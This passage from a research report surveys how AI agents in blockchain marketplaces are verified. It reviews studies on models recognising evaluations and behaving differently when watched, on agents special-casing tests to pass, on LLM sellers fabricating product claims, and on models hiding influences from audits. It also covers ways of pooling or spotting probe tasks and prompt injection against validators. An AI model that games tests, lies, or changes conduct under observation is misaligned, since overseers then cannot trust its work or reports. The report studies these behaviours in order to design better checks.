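GenLayer claims that combining different models makes the system more resilient to attacks and to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Random selection and separate checks are part of the design, but the claim about resilience is a prediction about how models err, and the nearest independent evidence is the research on panels. If three of five votes decided the result and each validator erred 10% of the time, the result would be wrong in about 0.9% of cases with independent errors, and in about 6% with a correlation of 0.56, using the same simple model of correlated errors as before.

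GenLayer's design could also make validators' errors overlap more. The validators all assess the leader's proposed result, so a plausible mistake by the leader reaches all of them, as would a hidden instruction in an agent's report. Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet*, a guide to one of the project's test networks, lists prompt injection that works on many models as an open research topic. Validators may also converge on the same model over time. If their income depends on agreeing with the majority, each has a reason to run the most common model, even when a less common one would catch mistakes that the rest miss.

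## Experiments on whether agents recognise checks and behave differently

A probe task misleads a relying party only if the agent recognises it as a test unprompted and then works more carefully than it would on a real order. Leading models can often tell tests from real use when researchers ask them to. There is less evidence that they do so unprompted, and experiments on whether they behave differently when tested have produced conflicting results.

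### Recognising a test when asked

Researchers usually measure recognition by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

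*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a finished transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether somebody would use the output or only score it. The share of answers that pointed to a test became the transcript's score. These scores separated tests from real use with an AUROC ranging from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested had the highest AUROC of the company's models.

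If a model's scores for tests and for real cases form two bell curves of equal width, an agent with an AUROC of 0.89 that mistakes 10% of ordinary jobs for tests would recognise about 67% of the tests. That would raise the required penalty in the earlier example from 19g to about 53g. At an AUROC of 0.76, the agent would recognise about 39% of the tests. The 90% recognition rate in the earlier example would require an AUROC of about 0.965, which is higher than any of these overall results.

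Unlike the models in the experiment, a marketplace agent is not asked whether an order is a test, and it has to decide before doing the work, without a finished transcript to read. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, provided the models answered honestly. They also used public benchmarks, which a model may remember from its training data. But a marketplace agent has clues that the transcripts lacked, such as the age of the client's wallet, so it could recognise tests more or less often than the models did.

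The scores also depend on how researchers word the question. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive for the conversation, but usually did when asked about its origin. The real conversations contained replies from various AI models, and in a separate experiment, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The 12 models were therefore not simply separating tests from real use. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests, whichever model did the rating.

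Some models mainly recognise the format of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how well 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could tell tests from real requests. The models had up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts from the collection by Needham and colleagues, 24 of the models beat chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so some tests looked like casual messages and some real requests looked like exam questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one version of Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, roughly the level of guessing.

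A validator could therefore keep many small models from recognising its probes by writing them like ordinary orders. Larger models seem to rely less on format, so this may work less well on the agents that clients most want to hire.

### Noticing without being asked

In experiments with open-weight models, the output seldom includes any mention of a possible test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six such models 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark and collected three answers to each. A judge model found no signs of suspicion in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. No more than 0.2% contained an explicit remark about a test or a deliberate change of approach.

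But a model may register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity while the models read prompts. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. This internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19). However, strengthening the signal in four of the models raised the judge's score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the signal can influence what a model writes.

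Other models mention tests far more often. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. They also cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results seemed unreliable.

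These rates can't be used as estimates for marketplace probes, because tests for scheming often place a model in a contrived situation, whereas an order for a code audit can look ordinary. A validator that can read the agent's reasoning should discard any probe that the agent identifies as a test, but it can't assume that the agent took the remaining probes for real orders.

### Does recognition change conduct?

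To find out whether suspecting a test affects what models do, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it insisted that the situation was real. The drop with a grader fits the worry that models behave better under observation, but both introductions seem to have made these models more cautious.

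A model may even behave worse when it treats a situation as a test, perhaps because nobody would be harmed. One DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of requests that the researchers presented as real and 10.7% of matching requests presented as hypothetical, although most of the difference came from ambiguous answers rather than compliance. In a Llama model, the researchers altered the internal signal that separates tests from real use. Harmful requests succeeded more often when they pushed the signal towards "test" and less often when they pushed it towards "real use", with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. A probe that tempts an agent to steal could therefore produce a false alarm if the agent treats the theft as a game.

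Recognition and conduct were largely unrelated across models. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures, including recognition of tests, the strength of the internal signal and sensitivity to the introductions. Only one of the 15 possible pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their conduct less when the introduction changed (a correlation of −0.79), and this correlation remained after the researchers controlled for model size.

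That result is mildly reassuring, but a comparison between models can't show whether any one model works harder on jobs it recognises as tests. With only 32 to 36 models in each comparison, the study could also have missed moderate correlations. A more direct experiment would give the same agent both probes and real orders, record which ones it suspects are tests, and compare the quality of its work on those with its work on the rest.

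### One sentence about being watched

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how mentioning a check in an agent's instructions affects cheating on programming tasks. Each task came with tests that the agent could read. In one version, a test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. To pass, the agent had to add a special case, such as a line that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Every pass therefore counted as cheating, and nobody had to judge the agent's intentions.

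Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 such tasks, compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 60 for Haiku 5.5. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks.

| Content of the added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
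| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

Sonnet's honest work hardly changed. It passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary versions of the tasks with each sentence, and 29 with none.

The plain rule worked best, even though it doesn't mention an observer. So the other sentences may have worked by reminding the model that special-casing is wrong, rather than by making it expect to be caught. Ghosh notes that the data can't separate the two explanations.

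If Sonnet were only avoiding detection, it might cheat wherever it expected not to be observed. To test this, Ghosh kept the sentence about recording and gave Sonnet a second command line, falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice and 24 when it had neither. It used the second command line in 7 of the 60 runs, mostly as a scratchpad, and wrote none of the four cheats through it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the original level of cheating, but it would probably have missed an effect half that size.

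A validator could ask clients to put such a sentence in every order. If only the probes contained it, agents could recognise the probes by it. In Ghosh's first experiments, 16 of 55 cheats appeared in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any test, so a notice that arrived halfway through the job would have been too late to affect those 16.

Asking the agent about its work afterwards also revealed cheating. When Ghosh asked the three models for a final report, they mentioned the special case in all 55 cheats. Without this request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. A registry could require a similar report on delivery. But these models lost nothing by admitting what they had done, whereas an owner with a deposit at risk could tell its agent not to disclose cheating.

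*Truthgate*, a preprint by one author at a company, tested these sentences on only one model and one type of task. All the notices described monitoring as certain, so the results don't show how an agent would respond if told that a validator checks one job in 20.

A notice can also affect style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between agents built on GPT-5.2. During a debate, the variety of the agents' vocabulary grew by 24% to 25% when the instructions announced monitoring by people, by about 22% when they announced monitoring by an AI system, and by about 18% when the agents had an audience but no monitoring. The study did not measure honesty or the quality of the arguments, so it adds little to the evidence on cheating. But it suggests that a notice may change how a report reads without improving its substance, which could mislead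 an LLM judge.

### Sellers that lose sales for lying

Telling an agent to be honest doesn't always work as well as it did for Ghosh. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which language models wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each seller knew some of the product's true features and could see its rivals' listings. The researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it. Although the sellers were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were fabricated, depending on the model.

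The researchers tried six versions of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict order and a checklist. Only a warning that sellers would lose their reputation if they made false claims helped much. When the instructions also pushed sellers to win by any means, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% with GPT-4.1-mini and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it remained at 81% with Gemma 3 and 72% with Llama 3.3. Ghosh's most effective sentence banned one specific trick, and such a ban may be easier to follow than a general instruction to be honest. Sonnet is also a newer model than any of these sellers, and it had no competitors.

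Yang and colleagues then made false claims expensive. The market operator couldn't check the features itself, so it reduced a seller's reputation in response to customer complaints by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ is the share the operator tolerates, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. With τ at about 7.5%, an honest seller that receives a few mistaken complaints loses nothing. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess complaints cost a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. This offsets the researchers' assumption that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often about their false claims. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong penalty that tolerated no complaints.

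The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote, although it reduced the sales of those that lied. The researchers then added a short note after any round in which a seller's reputation had fallen. It told the seller to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them, but did not mention honesty. When the sellers also kept the note in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A neutral note shown at the same times had almost no effect. Sellers that did not keep the note in memory stopped fabricating while their reputation was falling and started again once it recovered.

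Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the note itself may explain more of the change. When the researchers showed it in every round, sellers became honest even in the version of the market where lying carried no penalty.

The experiment suggests that a registry won't necessarily change how an agent works by taking its owner's deposit. The agent may never learn of the loss, or may not connect it with what it did. The owner has to change the agent's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, adding something like the note, or choosing another model. The penalty formula from the theory of spot checks therefore describes the owner's choices better than the model's. The experiment used only older models, and newer ones might respond to a penalty without help.

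The same sellers were bad at exploiting a rule they knew. When the researchers told them to fabricate only as much as the tolerated rate of complaints allowed, they fabricated 47% to 77% of the features they added, far more than the rule allowed without a penalty. An owner could do better with an ordinary program that tracks complaints and limits the number of false claims, so a validator shouldn't rely on an agent's poor arithmetic to protect a predictable checking rule.

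### When the agent's report decides what gets checked

Checks are particularly easy to avoid if the agent's own report determines where they fall. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in models' explanations of their answers. A model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. To check a rating, the researchers changed that part of the question several times and counted how often the answer changed. The penalty was the square of the difference between the rating and the measured influence.

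Suppose that changing one part of the question alters the answer half the time, and that a check consists of three such changes. An honest rating of 0.5 still receives an average penalty of about 0.083 when checked, because three trials can't give exactly one half. A false rating of 0 would receive an average penalty of about 0.333. But if the researchers concentrate their checks on the parts that the model rates as important, they never check a rating of 0, so the false rating receives no penalty.

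Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly self-interested program would do. When checks were allocated in proportion to the ratings, the program rated 37% of the factors zero and the rest truthfully. When every factor had a fixed chance of being checked, it rated all of them truthfully. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings restored truthful ratings in about 98% of cases, without increasing the total number of checks.

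Five real models then had to choose between an honest set of ratings and various false ones. When they could see the expected reward for each option, they nearly always chose the option with the highest one. They hid influences when the checks depended on the ratings, and told the truth when the checks did not. They adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the checking rule. In repeated rounds with feedback, their choices shifted in the predicted direction, but not consistently enough to match the theory.

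These experiments tested explanations of answers, not paid work, but the same weakness could affect a code audit. If a validator examines only the flaws that an auditor reports, it has nothing to check when the auditor reports none. A validator should therefore also check some reports at random, including those that list no flaws. It should also avoid letting agents decide which jobs are risky enough to check, because current models can exploit such a rule once somebody has worked out the rewards for them.

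### Pooling information about probes

Human workers have faced probe tasks for years. Companies that pay people online to label images or answer short questions often mix in "gold questions", to which they already know the answers. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes an attack in which workers pool information about the questions they receive to spot the gold ones. A company must reuse its limited stock of gold questions across many workers, so a question that keeps turning up is probably gold.

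Agents could do the same with less effort, and without a model that can recognise a test from its content. Suppose a validator has 50 programs with planted flaws and sends a random 20 of them to each agent. Two agents with the same owner would have about eight of these programs in common. Real clients would rarely order an audit of the same program from both agents, so the owner could find the eight by comparing hashes of the orders. Each further agent would reveal more of the 50.

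Pooling gets easier as the registry grows, because an owner can create Sybil identities to collect more probes. Unrelated owners could also share a list of hashes without revealing anything else about their clients. Renaming a few variables in each copy would defeat a comparison of hashes, but ordinary software can still detect that two programs are nearly the same. Using a new program for every probe is safest, but it makes the method more expensive. Experiments that show a model one transcript at a time can't measure the risk from pooling.

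### Making probes harder to recognise

Rewriting a test can remove some of the clues that models use to recognise it. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, identified words and phrases that made models more likely to label a prompt as a test. They then had a language model replace these with wording typical of real use in 200 prompts that models had confidently labelled as tests. Across six models with at most 14 billion parameters, rewriting changed the label in 48% of cases on average.

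Rewriting was less effective with the larger models in each family. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it changed 56% of the labels from the 4-billion-parameter version but only about 41% of those from the 12-billion-parameter version. The smallest models explained over 90% of their labels by format or by invented details such as mock websites. In the larger models, about 35% of the reasons involved the purpose of the request or the memory of a known benchmark, which rewriting is less likely to hide.

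Singh and Chaudhary raised the average to about 70% by also altering the models' internal activity. A validator can't do that to an agent it doesn't control, so the 48% figure is more relevant. It measures only a change of label, because the experiment didn't test whether models worked differently on the rewritten prompts.

Testers can avoid invented details altogether by building a test from real traffic. Li and colleagues describe a method called "production evaluations", which Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed in 2025. The tester takes a real conversation between a user and a model, removes the model's last reply and has the model under test write a new one. The model under test therefore sees the same kind of request it would get in use.

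The conversation can still contain traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. When Li and colleagues replaced as many as the last nine messages in real conversations, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Replacing the final part therefore isn't enough to make the whole conversation look like the new model's own, although this doesn't prove that models recognise such conversations as tests.

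This method may suit a code audit better than a long conversation, because the client can put the whole order in one message. With a past client's permission, a validator could remove confidential details from a completed order and send it to another agent. The validator would still need an answer key, and one source is programs in which somebody later found a serious flaw. It could send out the version from before the repair and see whether the agent finds the flaw. Flaws that the client found and repaired in private would make better tests, because the agent could look up a public flaw, or its model may have learned about it in training.

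A realistic order also needs a realistic setting. A validator that always pays the same price or never asks a follow-up question gives the agent clues that rewriting the order cannot remove. For an agent that moves money or deletes files, the validator must also supply a working copy of the accounts and systems involved, and small errors in the copy may reveal the test.

Validators can test how well their probes are disguised before relying on them. They could mix 100 probes with 100 real orders, include everything an agent would see, and ask several strong models to pick out the probes. If the models can't tell them apart, the AUROC should be close to 0.5, though with samples this small it could vary by about 0.08 either way by chance. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such recognition scores alongside safety test results, and a registry could ask validators to do the same. Validators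 would need to repeat the test whenever stronger models appear. If the probes remain easy to spot, a validator would do better to sample real work after delivery.

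## What registries and validator networks in use have shown

As of mid-May 2026, ERC-8004's Validation Registry had no confirmed deployment outside test networks, so validators have had little chance to try any of these methods in public. The standard's first months instead show how a registry works when client ratings are its main evidence. Accounts that appear to be under common control wrote most of those ratings. Without the ratings from these accounts, most rated agents would have none.

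### Registrations and working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, along with the linked files. Of 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base.

Owners who register an agent before adding its file usually add the file within a day, so a registration that is still empty after that rarely gets one. Bulk registration isn't always a sign of deceit. For example, an account linked to the Nookplot platform received 6,975 new agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

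A service that an agent lists may not work. ASPERN, which publishes data on agents and the money they handle, counted 941,317 registrations by October 2026, of which 22% had a readable file. It also contacted 2,579 hosts that serve agents, and 683 answered. Shen and colleagues' data show only 530,266 registrations for 1 September, so the two counts may cover different networks.

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), one of two smaller studies that looked at Ethereum alone, followed the first 10,000 agents there until 9 April. Only 67 listed a service, and 628 had a rating. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 13,000 Ethereum registrations on launch day, so nearly all of the sample probably registered that day. That may be why only 0.7% of these agents listed a service, compared with 3% in Xiong and colleagues' study.

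The second study, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covers Ethereum up to 9 June. OB-David found 1,652 agents with at least one client on record, close to the 1,559 rated agents that Xiong and colleagues had counted four weeks earlier. The agreement suggests that the basic counts are sound.

Most of the records in both smaller studies also contain little information. In OB-David's data, 89% of the agents with any client had only one. Of the 628 rated agents in Mafrur and Khusumanegara's study, 610 had ratings from only one client each, and one client had written 66% of all the ratings. A typical rated agent's average score was therefore one client's opinion, even if every rating was sincere.

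### How linked accounts shaped the ratings

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who were probably under common control by tracing where each one's money came from. A new blockchain account normally needs a little cryptocurrency for fees before it can act, and the ledger shows who sent the first payment. If account A first funded account B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. The researchers flagged reviewers who shared a source, including across blockchains, and recalculated agents' scores without them.

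| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Accounts funded from the same source may still be controlled by different people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay many unrelated customers from one address, and a platform may give all its users their first few cents. The rule can also miss accounts that share an operator, because the operator can fund each one from a different source. Xiong and colleagues ignored first payments from smart contracts when they applied the rule, so they could have missed groups funded that way.

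However, the behaviour of the largest groups makes coincidence unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

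Some agents still had a score after the researchers removed the flagged ratings, because reviewers who had not been flagged had also rated them. The median score among these agents fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by about nine on BNB Smart Chain, because the flagged ratings there had been lower than the others.

On Ethereum, the agents that clients might hire were the worst affected. Of the rated agents with a valid registration file and a listed service, 81% had flagged ratings. Removing those ratings cut the median score by 15.9 points among agents that still had a score. On Base, the groups seem to have rated agents almost indiscriminately, since 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file.

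### What a false rating costs

The median cost of posting one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues point out that a single rating can ruin a good record or lift a poor one, because the contract accepts almost any number and takes a plain average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one new score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

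Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack, but someone could still post several top marks, and the scores would not be comparable. On Ethereum, for instance, some reviewers used the label "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100. Other entries recorded an agent's revenue and averaged about 1,640. A median would be harder to distort than an average, but an operator with enough accounts could still control it by writing more than half of an agent's ratings.

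Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a false rating, so manipulation could be profitable in principle. But $0.70 is very little to steal, and the study doesn't establish why anybody wrote so many ratings or whether clients lost money because of them.

### Ratings with proof of payment

The standard lets reviewers attach proof of payment but doesn't require it. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on the three chains had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task, so counting only ratings from clients who can show that they paid would exclude nearly all of them.

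Only 770 ratings on Base cited a payment as proof, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings that cited nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proof is worth little, because the contract never checks it and a reviewer can enter anything.

The researchers' data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Of the 770 ratings, 669 contained a payment number that they could match to a real transfer on the blockchain. All but 57 of the 770 came from reviewers they had flagged, so at least 612 ratings cited a real payment and came from a flagged reviewer. Some operators may have hired their own agents, which costs little if the money comes back to them. Others may have quoted somebody else's payment. Or the reviewers may have been genuine customers who got their first funds from the same platform, in which case the flags are wrong.

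A stricter contract could rule out the second explanation by checking that the payment went from the reviewer to the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a check and a limit on how much any one source of funds can influence a score, but neither measure would test the quality of the work.

### What filtering does to a record

ERC-8004 leaves it to outside services to turn ratings into a useful score, so an agent's score can depend heavily on the service that calculates it. Quicknode's explorer page *Agent #2534* covers an agent on BNB Smart Chain that had 46 ratings from 15 clients, under labels such as "personality" and "knowledge". The ratings averaged about 82, but Quicknode excluded all of them because their labels were not on its approved list or their values were out of range.

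It still gave the agent a score of 25 out of 100, with "medium" confidence. Client feedback, which makes up about 59% of the formula, contributed nothing. All 25 points came from the remaining 41%, where the agent scored 33 for resistance to Sybil identities and 100 for reliability. A relying party could therefore see either an 82 or a 25 for the same agent, neither of which describes the quality of its work.

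### Has the Validation Registry launched?

Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists the Validation Registry as "mainnet pending" on every main network in its table. Working copies existed only on test networks, where the money has no value. According to Quicknode, the working group was still settling how to handle proofs from trusted hardware. The finding by Xiong and colleagues covers the period only up to 13 May, so the registry may have launched on a main network since then.

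ORIGIN Protocol reportedly verified the first ERC-8004 agent on 4 March 2026, with a score of 89 out of 100. This would show only that one validator had published a score. If the official registry was still pending on main networks seven weeks later, ORIGIN must have recorded the score elsewhere, such as in its own system or on a test network.

If validation launched in its published form, an agent's owner could still create a false record by naming a validator it controls and getting a perfect result for the price of a few transactions. But rivals could not attack an agent the way they can through ratings, because they can't request a check of somebody else's agent.

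### Nillion's check that an agent responds

In February 2026, Nillion launched what it calls the first decentralised validation layer for ERC-8004, on a test version of its own network, Blacklight. A check works as follows:

1. The owner registers the agent and gives a web address at which validators can reach it.
2. Anyone requests a check by quoting the agent's number.
3. A smart contract draws a committee of validators at random, with odds weighted by stake.
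4. Each member calls the web address and looks for a response code in the 200s, which a web server sends when it has handled a request successfully.
5. The members submit their results, and after a fixed period the contract records the outcome they agree on.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the published standard because the owner doesn't choose the validators or the time of the check. The check also requires almost no work from a validator, so the verifier's dilemma described earlier is mild. When most registrations are placeholders, a reliable sign that something answers at the address is useful.

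But the check tests almost nothing else. A placeholder page that responds to every request would pass, and so would a code auditor that never reads the code it receives, or one whose language model has stopped working while its web page stays up. Because the owner supplies the address, a response also doesn't show that the address leads to the service that clients hire.

Some working agents could also fail the check because they charge through x402, a payment protocol in which the server answers an unpaid request with code 402, "Payment Required". That code is not in the 200s, so the committee would record no valid response. The owner can avoid this by supplying a separate free address for the check, but then the committee would be testing an address that paying customers never use.

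Nillion described plans for richer checks, which were not part of the February launch. Owners would publish instructions telling validators what to test, such as whether the agent answers known test cases correctly, stays consistent over time or completes a task with several steps. The instructions would be public so that others could judge how demanding they are. Nillion said it was still working on how to protect validators from harmful instructions.

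Public instructions would also show the agent the test cases, so it could store the answers and wouldn't need to recognise a probe from its wording. Owners would have an interest in writing easy tests, too. One solution would be to publish a program that generates new test cases and have the committee supply a secret random number for each check. The public could then inspect the type of test without learning the answers in advance.

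AgentChain's dispute procedure is a more demanding check. Its developers report a trial of it in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues, but the trial didn't reach a verdict, so it doesn't show how the procedure handles a real disagreement.

### Bittensor's paid graders

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services in its own currency, has used paid validators for years. It consists of subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering questions or predicting prices. Validators send tasks to participants called miners, grade the results and regularly submit weights, which are the shares of the rewards they think each miner deserves.

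The network caps the weights each miner receives, then averages them in proportion to the validators' stake. The cap is the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner weights of 10%, 12% and 50%. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 12%, but only the one with 25% gave more. The network therefore cuts the 50% to 12%, and the miner's combined weight is 11.2% instead of 20.7%.

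This makes it difficult for a validator with little stake to enrich a miner it favors. But if validators with more than half the stake collude, the rule protects them, because it cuts the higher weights that an honest minority gives to good miners.

Validators also earn rewards, which depend on their stake and on how closely their weights match the combined, stake-weighted result. When weights were public as soon as validators submitted them, some validators had a reason to stop grading miners and submit a copy of that result as their own. Copying saved them the work of testing, and a copier could match the result more closely than an honest validator whose tests contained some random error.

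Copying is more harmful than idleness because it makes validators' opinions look more independent than they are. If validators with 20% of the stake test the miners and the rest copy them, the ledger shows near-unanimous agreement even though validators with only a fifth of the stake did any testing. A mistake by the validators who test then spreads to the rest.

Bittensor responded with commit-reveal, a form of the sealed voting described earlier, in which weights become readable only after a delay. A copier can therefore see only old weights. If miners' performance has changed in the meantime, those weights will differ from the new consensus and the copier will earn less.

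Delaying the release of weights discourages copying only if miners' rankings change during the delay. In a subnet where the same miners stay on top for weeks, last week's weights are nearly as good as today's, so copying is still profitable. A longer delay makes copies more outdated, but a new miner that does good work also has to wait longer for the grades that earn it money.

In 2025, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun analysed ledger data from 64 active Bittensor subnets. They found that a few participants held much of the stake and collected much of the reward, and that rewards depended far more on stake than on performance. Both work at FLock, another blockchain AI company, so they are outside Bittensor but have an interest in how it is judged. They proposed capping the influence of the largest stakes and tying more of the reward to performance.

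The finding matters for any registry that selects or pays validators by stake, because the largest holders then have the most influence over grades, whether or not they grade well. The ledger records the weights validators give miners but not the miners' work, so it can't show whether the miners with the highest weights gave the best answers.

### A marketplace with paid evaluators

The Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) from Virtuals Protocol is closer to the code-audit example, because clients use it to hire agents for individual jobs. Xiong and colleagues traced how money moves through ACP on Base. The escrow works much like the one in ERC-8183, except that naming an evaluator is optional. If the job succeeds, the contract deducts a platform fee and an evaluator fee before it pays the agent.

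An evaluator that rejects the work therefore appears to earn nothing for the job. That would give it a reason to accept bad work even if it has never dealt with the agent. Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove this bias, but someone would then have to pay for evaluating failed jobs.

The available usage figures don't measure how well evaluators perform. ASPERN reports 1,176 suppliers on ACP, 412,718 jobs between agents on Base, and about $1.0 million in total payments between agents. If those payments were for those jobs, the average job was worth about $2.40. A check by a language model might be affordable at that price, but a human expert's review would not be.

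To judge the evaluators, a relying party would need to know how many jobs were evaluated, how many the evaluators rejected, and how often independent reviews agreed with their decisions. Without those figures, a large number of completed jobs could reflect good work, lenient evaluators or jobs that nobody evaluated.

### What the ledgers leave out

Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses, but this doesn't prove that the other reviewers' ratings are false. A client that paid by card or in another cryptocurrency, or tried a free service, would look the same as one that had never used the agent. The method therefore gives a minimum for how many ratings have no x402 payment behind them, but not for how many are fake.

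Even a visible payment is often hard to connect to an agent. Several agents may share one wallet, so a payment to it doesn't identify which agent did the work. ACP payments all go to the same escrow, which later pays the agent at an address recorded for the job. In Xiong and colleagues' data, none of those addresses matched a wallet that an agent had declared under ERC-8004. An agent could therefore complete hundreds of evaluated jobs on ACP without any of the payments appearing in its ERC-8004 record.

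Payers are also hard to identify. ASPERN could identify only 1,080 of 572,437 paying addresses (about 0.2%) as known agents. OB-David found that ordinary accounts wrote most of the ratings on Ethereum and that agents rarely rated each other. But software can operate ordinary accounts too, so this doesn't show how many of the reviewers were human.

In the discussion of OB-David's results, one participant asked whether agents might be assessing each other elsewhere and recording little of it on Ethereum. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation and pointed to Ethereum's high transaction fees. Private records could show more real activity than the ledger does, but they would not make the public ratings more reliable.

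The quality of unchecked work is even harder to determine, because a careless audit that the client accepts leaves the same ledger entries as a careful one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to place real orders with a random sample of agents and check the work they delivered, which none of these studies did.
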